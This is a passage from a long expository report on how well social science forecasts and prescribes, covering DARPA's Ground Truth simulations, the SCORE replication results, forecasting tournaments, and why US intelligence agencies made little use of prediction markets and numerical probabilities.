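| Disaster response | Johns Hopkins | 25% / 77% | 13% / 40% | 31% / 66% |

In 16 of the 18 tests, fewer than half of the predictions fell within the range that the builders had defined as acceptable, and the share varied from 4% to 75%. Prescriptions succeeded between 25% and 100% of the time, and did better than the same team's predictions in 16 of 18 comparisons. The two teams used different methods, yet their prescription scores were identical in five of the nine comparisons between the teams, so the difficulty of the questions probably mattered more than the method.

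Chance also limited the prediction scores. In the financial world, the builders found the right answer to each question by running the simulation once, with random numbers that the research teams did not know. Even a team that had discovered every rule would therefore have missed some answers.

Some of the prediction questions were very exact, such as how much wealth agent 96 in the financial world would have on day 1,100. One prescribe question was which group agent 14 should join to be happiest on day 1,200. That world had only ten groups in the first two rounds, so a random choice would be right about one time in ten, far more often than a guess at a sum of money.

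### Four per cent and a hundred per cent

In the second round in the urban world, only 4% of the Johns Hopkins team's predictions were acceptable, but its prescriptions scored 100%. The details greatly weaken this result as evidence that a government can choose the right policy without being able to predict anything.

Züfle and colleagues describe a predict test that starts on the same simulated date as the second-round prescribe test. Teams had to forecast how many people would visit each of five recreation sites over the following 30 days, how many meetings would take place there each day, which sites each of 100 named people would visit, and the average number of visits a day. They made these forecasts for an unchanged city and for one where a third of the recreation sites had closed. When the builders ran the simulation eleven times, the number of visitors to one site varied only moderately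 between runs, except on days when a flash mob drew people elsewhere. The test was hard, but the Chicago team still scored 35% in that round.

The prescribe test was a single task, so a score of 100% means one success. The teams had to choose 200 of the city's more than 4,000 inhabitants, and the builders removed everybody else. The goal was for those 200 to have as many friends among themselves as possible a month later.

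Each team could also try up to four selections and see the results before submitting its answer. *Does big data serve policy?* (Graziul, Belikov and colleagues, 2022) gives the Chicago team's figures.

| How the Chicago team chose the 200 people | Average number of friends in the final week |
|---|---|
| At random (supplied by the builders) | 5.05 |
| Same mix of ages, education and incomes as the city | 6.15 |
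| A matched sample, to learn about the effect of location and other features | 5.87 |
| People living close together | 6.36 |
| Clusters of homes whose residents had many friends | 15.04 |
| Final answer, also based on clusters | 14.10 |

The first three trials barely improved on a random choice, but the fourth tripled the number of friends. A team with only one attempt might well have submitted one of the weak selections. A government cannot try each of four policies for a month from the same starting date and then choose one.

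The builders' own trials confirm that the task required only a little knowledge. Picking the most sociable people worked better than picking at random, and picking sociable people from one neighbourhood worked better still, because people scattered across the city rarely met. A team that understood those two things did not need to know how many people would visit a particular site on a given day.

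The evaluators may also have used an easier standard for prescriptions. Naugle (2020), in slides on the results, defines the prescribe score as the share of prescriptions that moved the outcome in the desired direction, while the later paper defines it as the share in an acceptable range. If the right direction was enough and prescriptions were compared with the random selection, even the Chicago team's first trial would have counted as a success.

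Choosing a good measure can still be easier than predicting an outcome. In the third round, which included an epidemic, both teams again scored 100% on prescriptions in the urban world and only about 30% on predictions. Graziul and colleagues report that their predictive model disappointed them, but that they could choose good measures using logic and rough estimates of how well each would work. They needed to know which measure would prevent more infections, not how many infections there would be. But if the better measure depends on how large the epidemic becomes, they would also need to predict its size. For example, closing recreation sites might be best in a large outbreak but wasteful in a small one.

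### Did simplicity, understanding or data help?

The evaluators expected research teams to do worse in more complex worlds, to predict and prescribe better when they understood the causes, and to do better with more data. Naugle and colleagues found no strong support for any of these hypotheses.

In several tests, scores were higher in more complex worlds. But the research teams worked on those worlds last, when they had more data and practice, so this result does not show that complexity helps.

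Taken alone, a team's understanding of the causes had no significant relationship with its success at prediction or prescription. Differences in explain scores accounted for 1% of the variation in prediction scores and 9% of the variation in prescription scores. One reason may be that the teams made little use of their findings from the explain test in the later tests, as they told the evaluators. They may also have found too few of the causes to help. A team that knows 15% of the causal links may not know the ones that affect the question.

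Causal understanding looked much more important when the evaluators combined it with other factors. A model with four factors, including the score for finding variables, accounted for 66% of the variation in prescription scores. But there were only 18 of those scores, and the evaluators could choose four factors from their 22 in 7,315 ways, so some combination is likely to fit the scores well by chance. The evaluators penalised models for using more factors, but that does not make up for searching through so many combinations.

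No measure of data collection was significantly related to any score, which surprised the research teams, who had complained that a shortage of data was holding them back. However, the number of experiments a team ran added a little to some of the combined models for the explain test. Data collection alone accounted for 14% of the variation in prescription scores and none of the variation in prediction scores.

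A comparison by a team from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory gives better evidence because it kept the methods the same. The team ran them on the data Chicago had collected in the first round, then on the data from Johns Hopkins, and then on everything the simulations had produced. The table gives the team's precision and recall for the causal arrows.

| World | Chicago's data | Johns Hopkins's data | All the data |
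|---|---|---|---|
| Urban life | 0.04 / 0.02 | 0.02 / 0 | 0.04 / 0.06 |
| Financial governance | 0.06 / 0.03 | 0.06 / 0.05 | 0.03 / 0.02 |
| Disaster response | 0.13 / 0.14 | 0.12 / 0.16 | 0.28 / 0.26 |
| Geopolitical conflict | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0.01 / 0.10 |

Having all the data roughly doubled the scores in the disaster world but lowered them in the financial world. In the other two worlds, the team found a few more correct arrows, but nearly all the arrows it drew were still wrong. Volkova, Arendt and colleagues (2023) conclude in *Explaining and predicting human behavior and social dynamics in simulated virtual worlds* that existing methods for discovering causes struggle with large, noisy datasets that mix different kinds of variable and leave some variables out. For example, more records of where households live and whether they are happy would not show a researcher that a third, unrecorded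 variable exists.

The programme did not show that data are unimportant. In the third round, when the teams had full data for the predict test, five of the six prediction scores were higher than in the second round, even though the worlds had become more complex. Graziul and colleagues also say that they improved with time and additional data. Data, practice and complexity all increased together, so nobody can tell their effects apart. Naugle warned in the slides that the sample was small, the results were noisy and the trends were not statistically significant. With two main research teams and four very different worlds, the programme could have detected only a very large effect.

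### What misled the Chicago team

Graziul and colleagues are unusually frank about their mistakes. They inferred that agents in the urban world lived in families because one variable was named "has Child", but the variable only meant that the agent had higher expenses. The builders renamed their variables in the second round to prevent such errors.

The opposite mistake was to overlook something because it seemed too obvious. The urban world had a separate process for eating, which the team never identified because records of people entering restaurants appeared to explain everything about hunger. In the third round, this process was crucial to the spread of the disease. In the geopolitical world, the agents' aims changed with their experiences. The team misread much of the data because it assumed that each agent was always trying to maximise something.

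An interview might have cleared up some of this. The team wanted to use ethnography, in which a researcher lives among people and watches them, but found it practically impossible. In a real city, an observer trying to explain why people spend less time at one kind of site than at another might notice that only one kind has a clock on the wall. In the simulation, every agent knew the time and each site had a fixed visit length, so an observer would have found no further explanation.

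The researchers' backgrounds also made a difference. Sociologists on the team assumed that people look for friends who resemble them, but in the simulation, people chose places that suited their interests and made friends with whoever else was there. Both accounts predict that friends will be alike, but they imply different ways to create more friendships. The first suggests introducing similar people to each other, and the second suggests opening more places to meet.

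Sophisticated methods did not make up for wrong assumptions about how the simulated world worked. To forecast the epidemic, the team tried neural networks designed for data about who is connected to whom, but these never matched a simple textbook model that only counts how many people are susceptible, infected and recovered. The team later learned that the simulation's builders had used a similar model to spread the disease. The simple model's success therefore partly reflects how the builders wrote the program, and is weaker evidence that the model would forecast a real epidemic well.

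The team did gain from having people try competing approaches. In the second round it held contests on TopCoder, a website where programmers compete for prizes, and 686 people registered. Contestants suggested causes ranging from boredom to volcanic eruptions. Many of their solutions were based on misunderstandings of the data or added nothing, partly because the data kept changing and the contestants got no feedback on their scores.

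In the friendship task, one contestant had independently used clusters of homes, as the team had in its successful fourth trial. This persuaded the team to keep that approach for its final answer. The changes it made after seeing the contestant's version slightly lowered the result, from 15.04 to 14.10, so the benefit was confidence in an idea the team already had. The idea came from a member trained in geographical analysis, and the builders of the urban world were mostly geographers. In a world built by sociologists, a different member might have had the winning idea. A team cannot know beforehand which view will fit, so trying several is sensible, but it works best when somebody can score them before the team has to decide, as the builders did here.

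### Would the results hold in a real society?

A method that works in a simulated society may fail in a real one, because the simulation's builders decided what could happen in it. All four simulated worlds used agents that followed programmed rules, and all were far simpler than any real society. Naugle and colleagues accept this, and say that whether the results carry over is an obvious question. They say it was outside the scope of a first programme, which already had to find out whether such tests were possible at all. They defend simulations on the grounds that nobody has a complete account of what causes what in a real society, so researchers can fully check a causal explanation only in a world that somebody has built.

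Scores were low in the simulated societies, but they could be higher or lower in a real one, even though a real society is more complicated. Researchers studying a real city know what having a child involves and that people need to eat, while the programme deliberately made much of that knowledge useless or misleading. Graziul and colleagues suspect that some of their trouble with names and definitions came from the programme's design. On the other hand, researchers studying a real society cannot rerun history with one thing changed.

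Naugle and colleagues propose an experiment to test whether the methods that do best in simulations also do best on real systems. Researchers would pair each simulation with a real system that it resembles, measure how similar the two are, and apply the same methods to both. If the methods that did best in a simulated hurricane also did best at forecasting who evacuates before a real one, an agency would have a reason to trust the simulation when choosing between methods.

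## How reliable the underlying social science is

The builders of a simulated society know its rules, but forecasters of real societies take many of their ideas about causes from published research. Mistakes in that research pass into their forecasts, and some methods are more exposed to them than others. The Political Instability Task Force used earlier studies only to choose which variables to try, and estimated the weights itself. A simulation often needs to take the size of an effect from earlier studies as well. If a published study finds that a 10% rise in bread prices brings 50% more protests, when the true figure is 20%, a simulated city built on that study will have too many protests whenever bread prices rise, however well the program works.

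### Significant but not much use

Even a correct finding may not help a forecaster. Ward, Greenhill and Bakke (2010), in *The perils of policy by p-value*, complained that large statistical studies of civil war had produced many significant results but did little to help anticipate when war would begin. A result is conventionally called significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time, but the effect may still be far too small to distinguish countries that will have a civil war from those that won't.

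A statistically significant finding may barely improve forecasts. Suppose researchers have 10,000 country-years, half of them with below-average rainfall, and civil wars begin in 120 of the dry years and 70 of the wet ones. Chance would produce a gap that large less than once in a thousand tries, so the result is publishable. But forecasting 2.4% for dry years and 1.4% for wet ones, instead of the base rate of 1.9% for all of them, improves the Brier score only from 0.01864 to 0.01861.

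Ward, Greenhill and Bakke examined two of the most influential models of civil war and found that a variable's statistical significance was a poor guide to how much it added to the predictions. Following this warning, Radean and Beger (2025), in *Not so average after all*, advise researchers to report the effect for each country as well as the average. A reform that lowers the risk of war by one percentage point on average across twenty countries may lower it by five points in four of them and do nothing in the other sixteen, and a minister would want to know which countries benefit.

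Journals also distort the evidence by mostly publishing statistically significant results. Suppose the true correlation between two things is 0.10, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A study of 206 people needs a correlation of about 0.14 to reach significance, so every significant result from a study of that size exaggerates the effect.

### How SCORE rated published claims

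In 2019 DARPA began the Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence (SCORE) programme to find out which published claims can be trusted. The Pentagon uses social science to plan, guide investments and model societies, and repeating every study would cost far too much. Adam Russell, the programme manager who had the idea, wanted something like a credit score for research. According to The New York Times (2026), he hoped that officials could then tell findings that "might make for a book in the airport" from those fit to support a policy.

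The Center for Open Science, a non-profit that promotes open research, sampled 3,900 papers published in 62 journals between 2009 and 2018. Its staff and helpers extracted 7,066 claims by hand, tracing each one through its paper in three steps. *Context Selection for Hypothesis and Statistical Evidence Extraction from Full-Text Scientific Articles* (Koneru, Wu and Rajtmajer, 2026) describes these steps. In an invented example, the abstract might state that food aid improves relations with the authorities. The body of the paper would contain a narrower hypothesis, that families who receive parcels trust the mayor more. The results section would then give the size of the difference in trust and the probability of getting it by chance.

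The last step is hard to automate. Even when Koneru and colleagues gave four language models the paragraph containing the statistical evidence, the models scored only 0.47 to 0.55 on a measure that combines precision and recall, where 1 is perfect.

Two teams collected human ratings of how likely each claim was to hold up if the study were repeated. In the repliCATS project, people worked in small groups. Each person read the paper and gave a probability with a lower and an upper limit, then saw the others' figures and reasons and discussed them. Everyone then made a second estimate in private, and a formula combined the answers, so the group didn't have to agree. *Predicting reliability through structured expert elicitation* (Fraser, Bush and colleagues, 2023) reports that this took under half an hour per claim on average in workshops.

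The second team ran surveys and prediction markets. Other researchers would test only about 250 of the first 3,000 claims, so most forecasts would never be checked against a result. *Replication Markets* (2020) describes the team's solution, a way of rewarding forecasters that does not depend on the result.

Three more teams wrote programs to rate the claims. One team ran markets in which bots traded. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) describes bots trained on 402 earlier replications, using 41 facts about each claim, including the statistical evidence, the authors, the journal and the source of funding.

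### What held up

SCORE checked the claims in three ways. The table gives the final results, published in April 2026.

| Check | What the researchers did | Papers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | Same analysis, same data | 143 | 54% matched exactly, 74% at least approximately |
| Robustness | Other reasonable analyses, same data | 100 | 74% of reanalyses reached the original conclusion, 34% found an effect of almost the same size |
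| Replication | Same question, new data | 164 | 49% found a significant effect in the same direction |

In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026), each replication team wrote down its design in advance and had it reviewed, where possible by one of the original authors. About 40% of the papers showed no significant effect when replicated, and about 10% showed a significant effect that contradicted the original. The typical correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation it accounts for, so a forecaster who expected to account for about 6% of the variation would account for 1%. In political science, the typical correlation fell from 0.16 to 0.05, though those figures come from at most 15 papers.

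The 49% depends on the definition of a successful replication. Tyner and colleagues tried thirteen definitions and got rates from 29% to 75%. The most generous one pools the old and new data, so the original data help determine whether the study counts as replicated.

Some replications probably failed because the effect was real but small, so a failure does not prove the original finding wrong. The typical replication had a better than 99% chance of detecting an effect as large as the published one, but published effects tend to be too large. With 545 people, the typical number, a replication would detect a true correlation of 0.10 only about two times in three.

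Other failed replications may involve effects that have since disappeared. Tyner and colleagues ask how to repeat a 2009 study of American political behaviour that showed people President Obama. The new team can use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of the participants' own country, but has to guess which feature of Obama mattered. If the effect depended on him, the finding was true in 2009 but is no use for forecasting now.

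Most papers were never tested for reproducibility. Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, looked at 600 papers and found that the original authors made data available for only 24%. In political science, the share was about half. The researchers got at least approximately the same result 91% of the time when authors shared both data and computer code, but only 38% of the time when the dataset had to be rebuilt from public sources. The 74% in the table could therefore overstate how reproducible the literature as a whole is, since nobody could check the papers without data.

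Aczel and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, gave each dataset to at least five analysts, who decided for themselves how to answer the same question. Most agreed with the original study about whether there was an effect, but far fewer agreed about its size, which matters for anyone who takes the size of an effect from a single paper.

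The more findings a model rests on, the less likely it is that all of them hold up. If four independent findings each have an even chance of holding up, the chance that all four do is one in sixteen.

### Could anyone tell which claims would fail?

People could predict, to a useful degree, which published claims would replicate. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers*, by Mody and colleagues, compared ratings from prediction markets and repliCATS groups with the results of 37 replications. Given one claim that replicated and one that did not, either method rated the one that replicated higher about 76% of the time. The markets called 73% of the claims correctly and the repliCATS groups 68%. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) gives 78% and 76%, but it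 uses whichever metric worked best for each team, which tends to raise the figures.

Before SCORE's results, repliCATS had looked even better. In a 2019 trial, its groups were right about 84% of 25 claims from earlier replication projects. Fraser and colleagues advised caution, because most participants were psychologists judging psychology papers and some may have known the published outcomes.

Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026) report in *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* that their three systems, designed to predict the human experts' ratings, matched the spread of those ratings modestly well but failed to separate claims that replicated from claims that did not. This supports *ML is useful for many things, but not for predicting scientific replicability*, which questioned earlier papers that claimed success with machine learning.

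SCORE's systems used older techniques than today's language models do, so they are weak evidence about what software can do now. In 2025 the Center opened a three-round public contest on the same task. The score to beat was 0.25, the Brier score for always answering 50%.

| Round | Claims scored | Teams that beat 0.25 | Replicated, among the top-rated fifth | Replicated, among the bottom-rated fifth |
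|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 132 | 0 of 10 | about 4 points more than the bottom fifth | |
| 2 | 130 | 15 of 15 | 78% | 33% |
| 3 | 41 | 8 of 15 | 61% | 29% |

The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* counts only each team's best model, which again raises the scores. The claims in the first two rounds came from SCORE, and those in the third came from a separate project on health behaviour, where fewer findings replicated. The models could still rank the health behaviour claims by how likely they were to replicate, but were too confident about the ones they rated highest. Such ratings would be good enough for choosing which studies to repeat first, but a planner who wanted to rely on a particular finding would still need someone to repeat the study.

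### Next Generation Social Science

DARPA also tried to improve new research. Social scientists had mostly either run experiments on a few dozen people, often students, or analysed large datasets that show correlations but not causes. Next Generation Social Science, or NGS2, set out to run experiments online with thousands of varied volunteers. Its aim, according to DARPA's *NGS2*, was to find what explains and predicts collective identity, the sense of belonging to a group.

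Several teams worked on the same question. Each had to publish its predictions before collecting data, and outsiders evaluated its hypotheses and final analyses. The second cycle moved on to how groups innovate when they face competition, according to *Prediction scoring of data-driven discoveries for reproducible research* (2022), written by some of the evaluators.

The programme's visible output was mostly methodological. It produced a public archive of the teams' plans and work on scoring findings by how well they predict. DARPA lists the programme as complete, but its summary still describes only the planned work and contains no findings about identity.

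Large samples remove one of the distortions described above but make the other worse. A study of 5,000 people can detect a correlation of 0.10 without exaggerating it. In a study of that size, however, a correlation of 0.03 is also statistically significant, though it accounts for less than a thousandth of the variation.

### Social scientists against simple baselines

The Forecasting Collaborative, a large group of researchers led by the psychologist Igor Grossmann, asked social scientists to make forecasts instead of examining published papers. Its report, *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (2023), covers two tournaments. Teams received past data on measures such as life satisfaction, political polarisation, the mood of social media posts and racial bias in the United States, and forecast monthly values for the following year. The first tournament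 drew 86 teams and 359 forecasts. Six months later, 120 teams submitted 546 forecasts using newer data.

The organisers compared the forecasts with three baselines that need no theory. If life satisfaction has been 7.1, 7.0 and 6.8 over three months, the historical average gives a forecast of 6.97 for the next month, a random walk, which predicts no change, gives 6.8, and a straight line fitted to the points gives 6.67.

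On average, the social scientists were no more accurate than these baselines, or than the combined guesses of 802 members of the public. The first tournament began in spring 2020, and the pandemic made that year hard to forecast, but the baselines covered the same months and used the same data. Teams with published expertise in the subject they were forecasting were more accurate, which suggests that subject knowledge helps. Teams that mixed disciplines, used simpler models and started from past data also did better. The Good Judgment Project gave its volunteers much the same advice.

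### Whether prediction is the right test

Political scientists who build forecasting models tend to think results like these should change how their field works. *Toward a new generation of conflict prediction* (Ward et al., 2013) calls prediction one gold standard for developing models of conflict. Testing a model on new events shows whether it merely fits the past. It can also show which of several rival theories, all with statistically significant results, captures a real pattern.

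Many social scientists accept predictive accuracy as a test of early warnings but not of policy advice. In *Being Policy Relevant in Peace Research means Forecasting*, researchers at and around the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) expect early-warning models to rely more on data, but they expect theory-based models to remain crucial for finding factors that a policy could change. In the Ground Truth programme, better explanations did not clearly lead to better prescriptions, though the teams had found few of the causes.

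The philosopher Charles Taylor raised a more radical objection in *Interpretation and the Sciences of Man* (1971), arguing that what people do depends on how they understand themselves, and that this understanding changes in ways nobody can describe beforehand. Alasdair MacIntyre, in *After Virtue* (1981), used the wheel as an example. Anyone in the Stone Age who predicted its invention in any detail would have had to explain what a wheel was, and would thereby have invented it. On this view, an anthropologist who shows what a strike meant to the strikers has succeeded, even if nobody foresees the next strike. SCORE has no bearing on such work because it left out qualitative research.

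The objection is a good reason not to close anthropology departments for failing to forecast, and it counts against Project Camelot's aim of building a general model of societies. But the superforecasters' record shows that short-range forecasting isn't hopeless, and the objection gives an agency no reason to treat an interpretation as a reliable guide to events when no one has scored its accuracy.

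Passing a predictive test doesn't show that a finding's explanation is right, either. Tyner and colleagues point out that an original study and its replication can share the same faulty measure, so the result recurs with the same wrong explanation. For example, a survey might find year after year that people in garrison towns express more trust in the army, but only because they are afraid to say otherwise. That finding would predict the next survey very well but badly mislead a commander who relied on the town's support.

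## Why agencies made little use of accurate forecasts

Hardly anyone in authority saw the forecasts from the American intelligence agencies' classified prediction market. IARPA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the agencies, opened the market in 2010. One official told Samotin and colleagues that finished intelligence reports had cited it perhaps 10 to 20 times over the next ten years, or about once for every 10,000 to 20,000 forecasts.

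### A market without an owner

IARPA develops tools but does not run them, so it needs another agency, called a transition partner, to operate and fund each tool after the research ends. The National Intelligence Council, which writes the agencies' joint assessments, took on the market for a while and then handed it back. IARPA's leaders decided that running a finished system was not their job. The funding ended in 2020, without a scandal like the one that shut down DARPA's Policy Analysis Market.

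ACE had a slightly more lasting effect. The agencies gave their analysts the Good Judgment Project's short course in probability, but none of the officials Samotin and colleagues interviewed knew of any attempt to include the project's polls in finished reports.

Although the evidence for ICEWS's accuracy was weaker, the system had military sponsors and users and became a regular part of the defence budget. Two cases cannot prove much, but they suggest that a tool's survival depends more on having sponsors and users than on being accurate.

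Defence officials call the gap between research and regular use the "valley of death". According to a government audit quoted in *A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods* (Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen, 2022), the gap exists because the offices that buy equipment want a more mature product than the research offices are willing to pay for. That explanation doesn't quite fit the prediction market, which had been in use for ten years. Its problem was that no agency was responsible for introducing analytical tools to all the others.

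### What 25 officials said

Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals for half an hour each between June 2021 and May 2022. The interviewees ranged from regional analysts to a National Security Advisor, and had spent a median of 12 years in government. All of them knew about the market or ACE. The researchers drew five possible explanations for why agencies made little use of the forecasts from earlier work on how organisations adopt technology, how people react to risk and how bureaucracies behave. They then recorded which explanations each person's answers supported, which was often more than one.

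| Explanation | Interviewees | What they described |
|---|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics | 15 (60%) | Analysts gain nothing by using the forecasts, and no office has the job of promoting them |
| Lack of interest | 14 (56%) | Decision-makers do not find numerical probabilities useful |
| Doubt or ignorance about accuracy | 12 (48%) | Analysts and their readers do not know how good the forecasts have been |
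| Difficulty of use | 2 (8%) | Busy analysts have no time for a new tool |
| Opacity | 2 (8%) | People distrust a number when they cannot follow the method |

Some of the bureaucratic obstacles were personal. The market took no account of rank, so it threatened people who had built careers on knowing a region well. One interviewee thought that middle-ranking officials would fear a written record of their errors. An article on Lawfare, a website about law and national security, had given a similar explanation in 2021. Analysts also have to document the sources of their judgements, and the market's output was awkward to cite in the required form.

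One interviewee explained the lack of interest by arguing that few important decisions depend on whether the chance of something is 20% or 40%. Another thought the tools made intelligence "more accurate rather than more useful". One analyst, a former sceptic, had assumed that the market was for colleagues without enough real work to do.

Most of those who blamed a lack of interest thought one powerful supporter could fix it. They reasoned that if the president's daily briefing included the crowd's forecasts, other offices would soon want to use them. That is plausible, but powerful supporters leave office, and someone else would then have to take responsibility for the tool. Sixty per cent of the interviewees supported requiring analysts to mention the crowd's forecast and explain any disagreement with it. Opponents expected analysts to treat this as a formality.

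These percentages describe a small group, most of whom the researchers found through forecasting projects or earlier research, and some through other interviewees. Samotin and colleagues accept that the group is probably unrepresentative, that their five preset explanations could leave out others, and that officials may be wrong about why the market failed. The differences between the top three explanations are too small to rank them. The main question also asked how to make new forecasting projects permanent, which makes answers about offices and budgets more likely than answers about faults in the tool. Few analysts may have used the forecasts enough to find out whether they were hard to use.

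### Sherman Kent and the "poets"

The dislike of numbers is much older than the market. In March 1951 the CIA's Office of National Estimates told the government that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". A few days later a State Department official asked Sherman Kent, then the office's deputy head, what odds that meant. Kent said about 65–35 in favour of an attack, which surprised the official, because he and his staff had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the board members who had agreed on the wording. He recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that their odds in favour of an attack ranged from 20–80 to 80–20.

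With a colleague, Max Foster, Kent drew up a chart that gave each phrase a number.

| Phrase | Probability | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | about 6 points either way |
| Probable | 75% | about 12 points |
| Chances about even | 50% | about 10 points |
| Probably not | 30% | about 10 points |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | about 5 points |

Kent wanted to reserve the word "possible" for events whose odds nobody could estimate, and to forbid modifiers in front of it. This rule would have excluded phrases such as "serious possibility."

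Some colleagues liked the chart and pinned it to their office walls, while others laughed at it. Kent called his main opponents "poets", because they thought that a writer on such uncertain matters could convey only a general impression. He had no answer to one of their arguments, which was that many readers take only a general impression from such words, so a writer who uses "probable" to mean 75% may still fail to get the figure across. Similarly, a survey reported in Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* found that people broadly agreed on what "probable" meant but disagreed about many other expressions.

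One colleague complained that quoting odds would make the CIA sound like a betting shop. Kent replied that he would "rather be a bookie than a goddamn poet", according to *Beacon and Warning*, an essay on his career. But he gave up on an agreed vocabulary. When the CIA republished Kent's essay, its editors noted that his efforts to put numbers on judgements "did not prevail".

Readers of the estimates had other reasons to ignore them. Officials who agreed with an estimate learned nothing new from it, and those who disagreed attacked its methods or its writers. The office had also made some bad mistakes. In September 1962 it judged that the Soviet Union was unlikely to put nuclear missiles in Cuba, but American aircraft photographed them there the next month.

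In 2015 the Director of National Intelligence adopted a version of Kent's idea and tied standard phrases to ranges of probability. "Likely" now means 55% to 80%, a range that Ciocca and colleagues consider too wide. Suppose a raid is worth the danger only if the target is at least 70% likely to be there. If a report calls his presence "likely", the commander can't tell whether the probability is high enough to go ahead.

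### A "fair chance" at the Bay of Pigs

In February 1961 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed forces, reviewed the CIA's plan to land Cuban exiles and overthrow Fidel Castro, and wrote that it had "a fair chance of ultimate success". General David Gray, who drafted the report, later said that the chiefs had meant about three in ten, but the head of the Marine Corps thought the plan should have worked. The plan's supporters quoted the phrase in briefings, and President Kennedy came to believe that the chiefs had endorsed the invasion. *War and Chance* (Friedman, 2019) and *Superforecasting*, by Tetlock and Dan Gardner, both use the story to warn against vague language. In a later poll by the company Good Judgment, participants took "fair chance" to mean anything from 15% to 75%, according to *Vague verbiage in forecasting*. The median was 60%, about twice the figure Gray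 gave.

A numerical probability would probably have helped Kennedy, but it might not have stopped the invasion. In their memorandum, the chiefs also warned plainly that success depended on a large popular uprising or reinforcements, and that without them the Cuban army could eventually overrun the beachhead. The plan later changed, so the February odds were out of date by April.

The Secretary of Defense, Robert McNamara, understood that the Joint Chiefs thought the Bay of Pigs invasion would probably fail, and he still favoured going ahead. The State Department's *Memorandum for the Record* of the review held after it failed refers to a "marginal probability of success" and lists the reasons for proceeding anyway. One was that calling off the invasion would make the United States look unwilling to help others fight communism. Another was the feeling that there would never again be a chance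 to remove Castro without American troops.

Fifty years later, in April 2011, President Obama did ask for numbers on how likely it was that Osama bin Laden was living in a certain compound in Pakistan. The head of the CIA's bin Laden unit said 95%, and the agency's deputy director said about 60%. Teams assigned to argue the sceptical case gave estimates as low as 30% or 40%, and other estimates were around 70% or 80%. Obama reportedly said that the discussion had given him "not more certainty but more confusion".

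Obama's advisers had probabilities but no agreed way to combine them. The averaging step in the Good Judgment Project's formula would have turned estimates of 95%, 80%, 60% and 40% into about 75%. Since the advisers had seen much the same evidence, there was little reason to raise that figure. Obama could then have considered whether a three-in-four chance justified the danger of a raid, a decision that forecasters could not make for him.

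Friedman also tested whether officials are indifferent to probabilities, in experiments with more than 600 national security professionals. Many participants insisted that small differences in probability would not affect their choices, but the differences did affect them. Explicit probabilities also made participants more cautious about risking lives and money. This is good evidence that decision-makers treat 20% and 40% differently, though it doesn't show that a busy official would ask for the figure.

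Friedman suspects that deliberate vagueness, meant to make a policy look safer or to avoid blame, occurs mostly at the highest levels of government. If so, the market's supporters were seeking a powerful backer among the officials least likely to become one.

### Questions that can be scored, and questions that matter

The sceptics' best argument is that a question with a clear answer and a deadline may be too narrow for the decision at hand. Supporters of crowd forecasting make this point too. In *Collaborative Intelligence*, the Federation of American Scientists criticises IARPA's contests for using questions that were easy to write and settle, at the expense of relevance to policy. IARPA had a sound reason for using them, because measuring how accurate crowds are takes a great many scored questions. But an official who only wants advice has no use for most of those questions.

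Breaking a broad question into ones that can be scored takes some work. Suppose an ambassador wants to know whether a country's government will lose control of the north within two years. Nobody can score that question as it stands, and the answer would come too late anyway. The embassy's country specialist puts the risk at 30%. The staff then write questions that will have definite answers by 30 June, six months away, and ask a crowd to forecast them. For each question, the specialist says what the risk would be if the answer were yes and if it were no.

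| Question for 30 June | Crowd's chance of "yes" | Risk of losing the north if "yes" | If "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will rebels hold at least three of the twelve district capitals? | 20% | 80% | 17.5% |
| Will the government have paid its northern teachers every month? | 60% | 20% | 45% |
| Will the currency have fallen by more than 10%? | 30% | 31% | about 30% |

The figures in each row must combine to give the specialist's estimate of the risk today. In the top row, 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 17.5% = 30%. If fighting breaks out in March and the crowd raises its forecast for the district capitals from 20% to 50%, the estimated risk rises to 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 17.5%, or about 49%, which gives the ambassador an early and fairly precise reason to worry. If the crowd becomes almost certain that the currency will fall, the estimated risk hardly changes. The currency question is the easiest to settle,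 since anyone can look up the exchange rate, but it is the least useful to the ambassador.

The specialist's two columns are the weak point, because nobody can check them by 30 June, and a specialist who has misunderstood the country will turn an excellent crowd forecast into bad advice. Expertise is therefore still necessary, but the specialist has to write it down. The table also doesn't show how to keep the north. For that, the staff would need conditional forecasts, for example of what would happen if foreign donors paid the teachers.

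Officials disagree about which forecasting questions to ask. Samotin and colleagues interviewed one who wanted the questions to be guided by the National Security Council's requests, and another who preferred short-term questions so that analysts would quickly learn how accurate their forecasts were. The council's concerns often stretch over years, so a platform that tries to serve both officials will need a mix of short-term and long-term questions.

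A crowd's probability also comes without reasons. One interviewee said that readers struggled to interpret a figure without the logic behind it, which the market did not collect systematically. Written reports supply reasons, which proved useful to other analysts in Stastny and Lehner's study. An agency that replaced its reports with a market would lose those reasons. Samotin and colleagues and Ciocca and colleagues recommend using both reports and markets.

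### Attempts since the market closed

The British government started a forecasting platform called Cosmic Bazaar in 2020. It is unclassified and uses polls instead of a market. Civil servants, diplomats and intelligence analysts take part voluntarily, and the platform ranks them by accuracy but offers no prize. By April 2021, 1,300 forecasters from 41 government departments and several allied countries had made more than 10,000 forecasts. By November the number of forecasts had reached 19,000.

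Ciocca and colleagues present Britain's Cosmic Bazaar as a possible model for the United States. Their figures count its participants and forecasts, but the American market also had plenty of both, and reports hardly ever cited it. A fair comparison would need the number of British assessments that used a Cosmic Bazaar forecast, which Ciocca and colleagues do not give.

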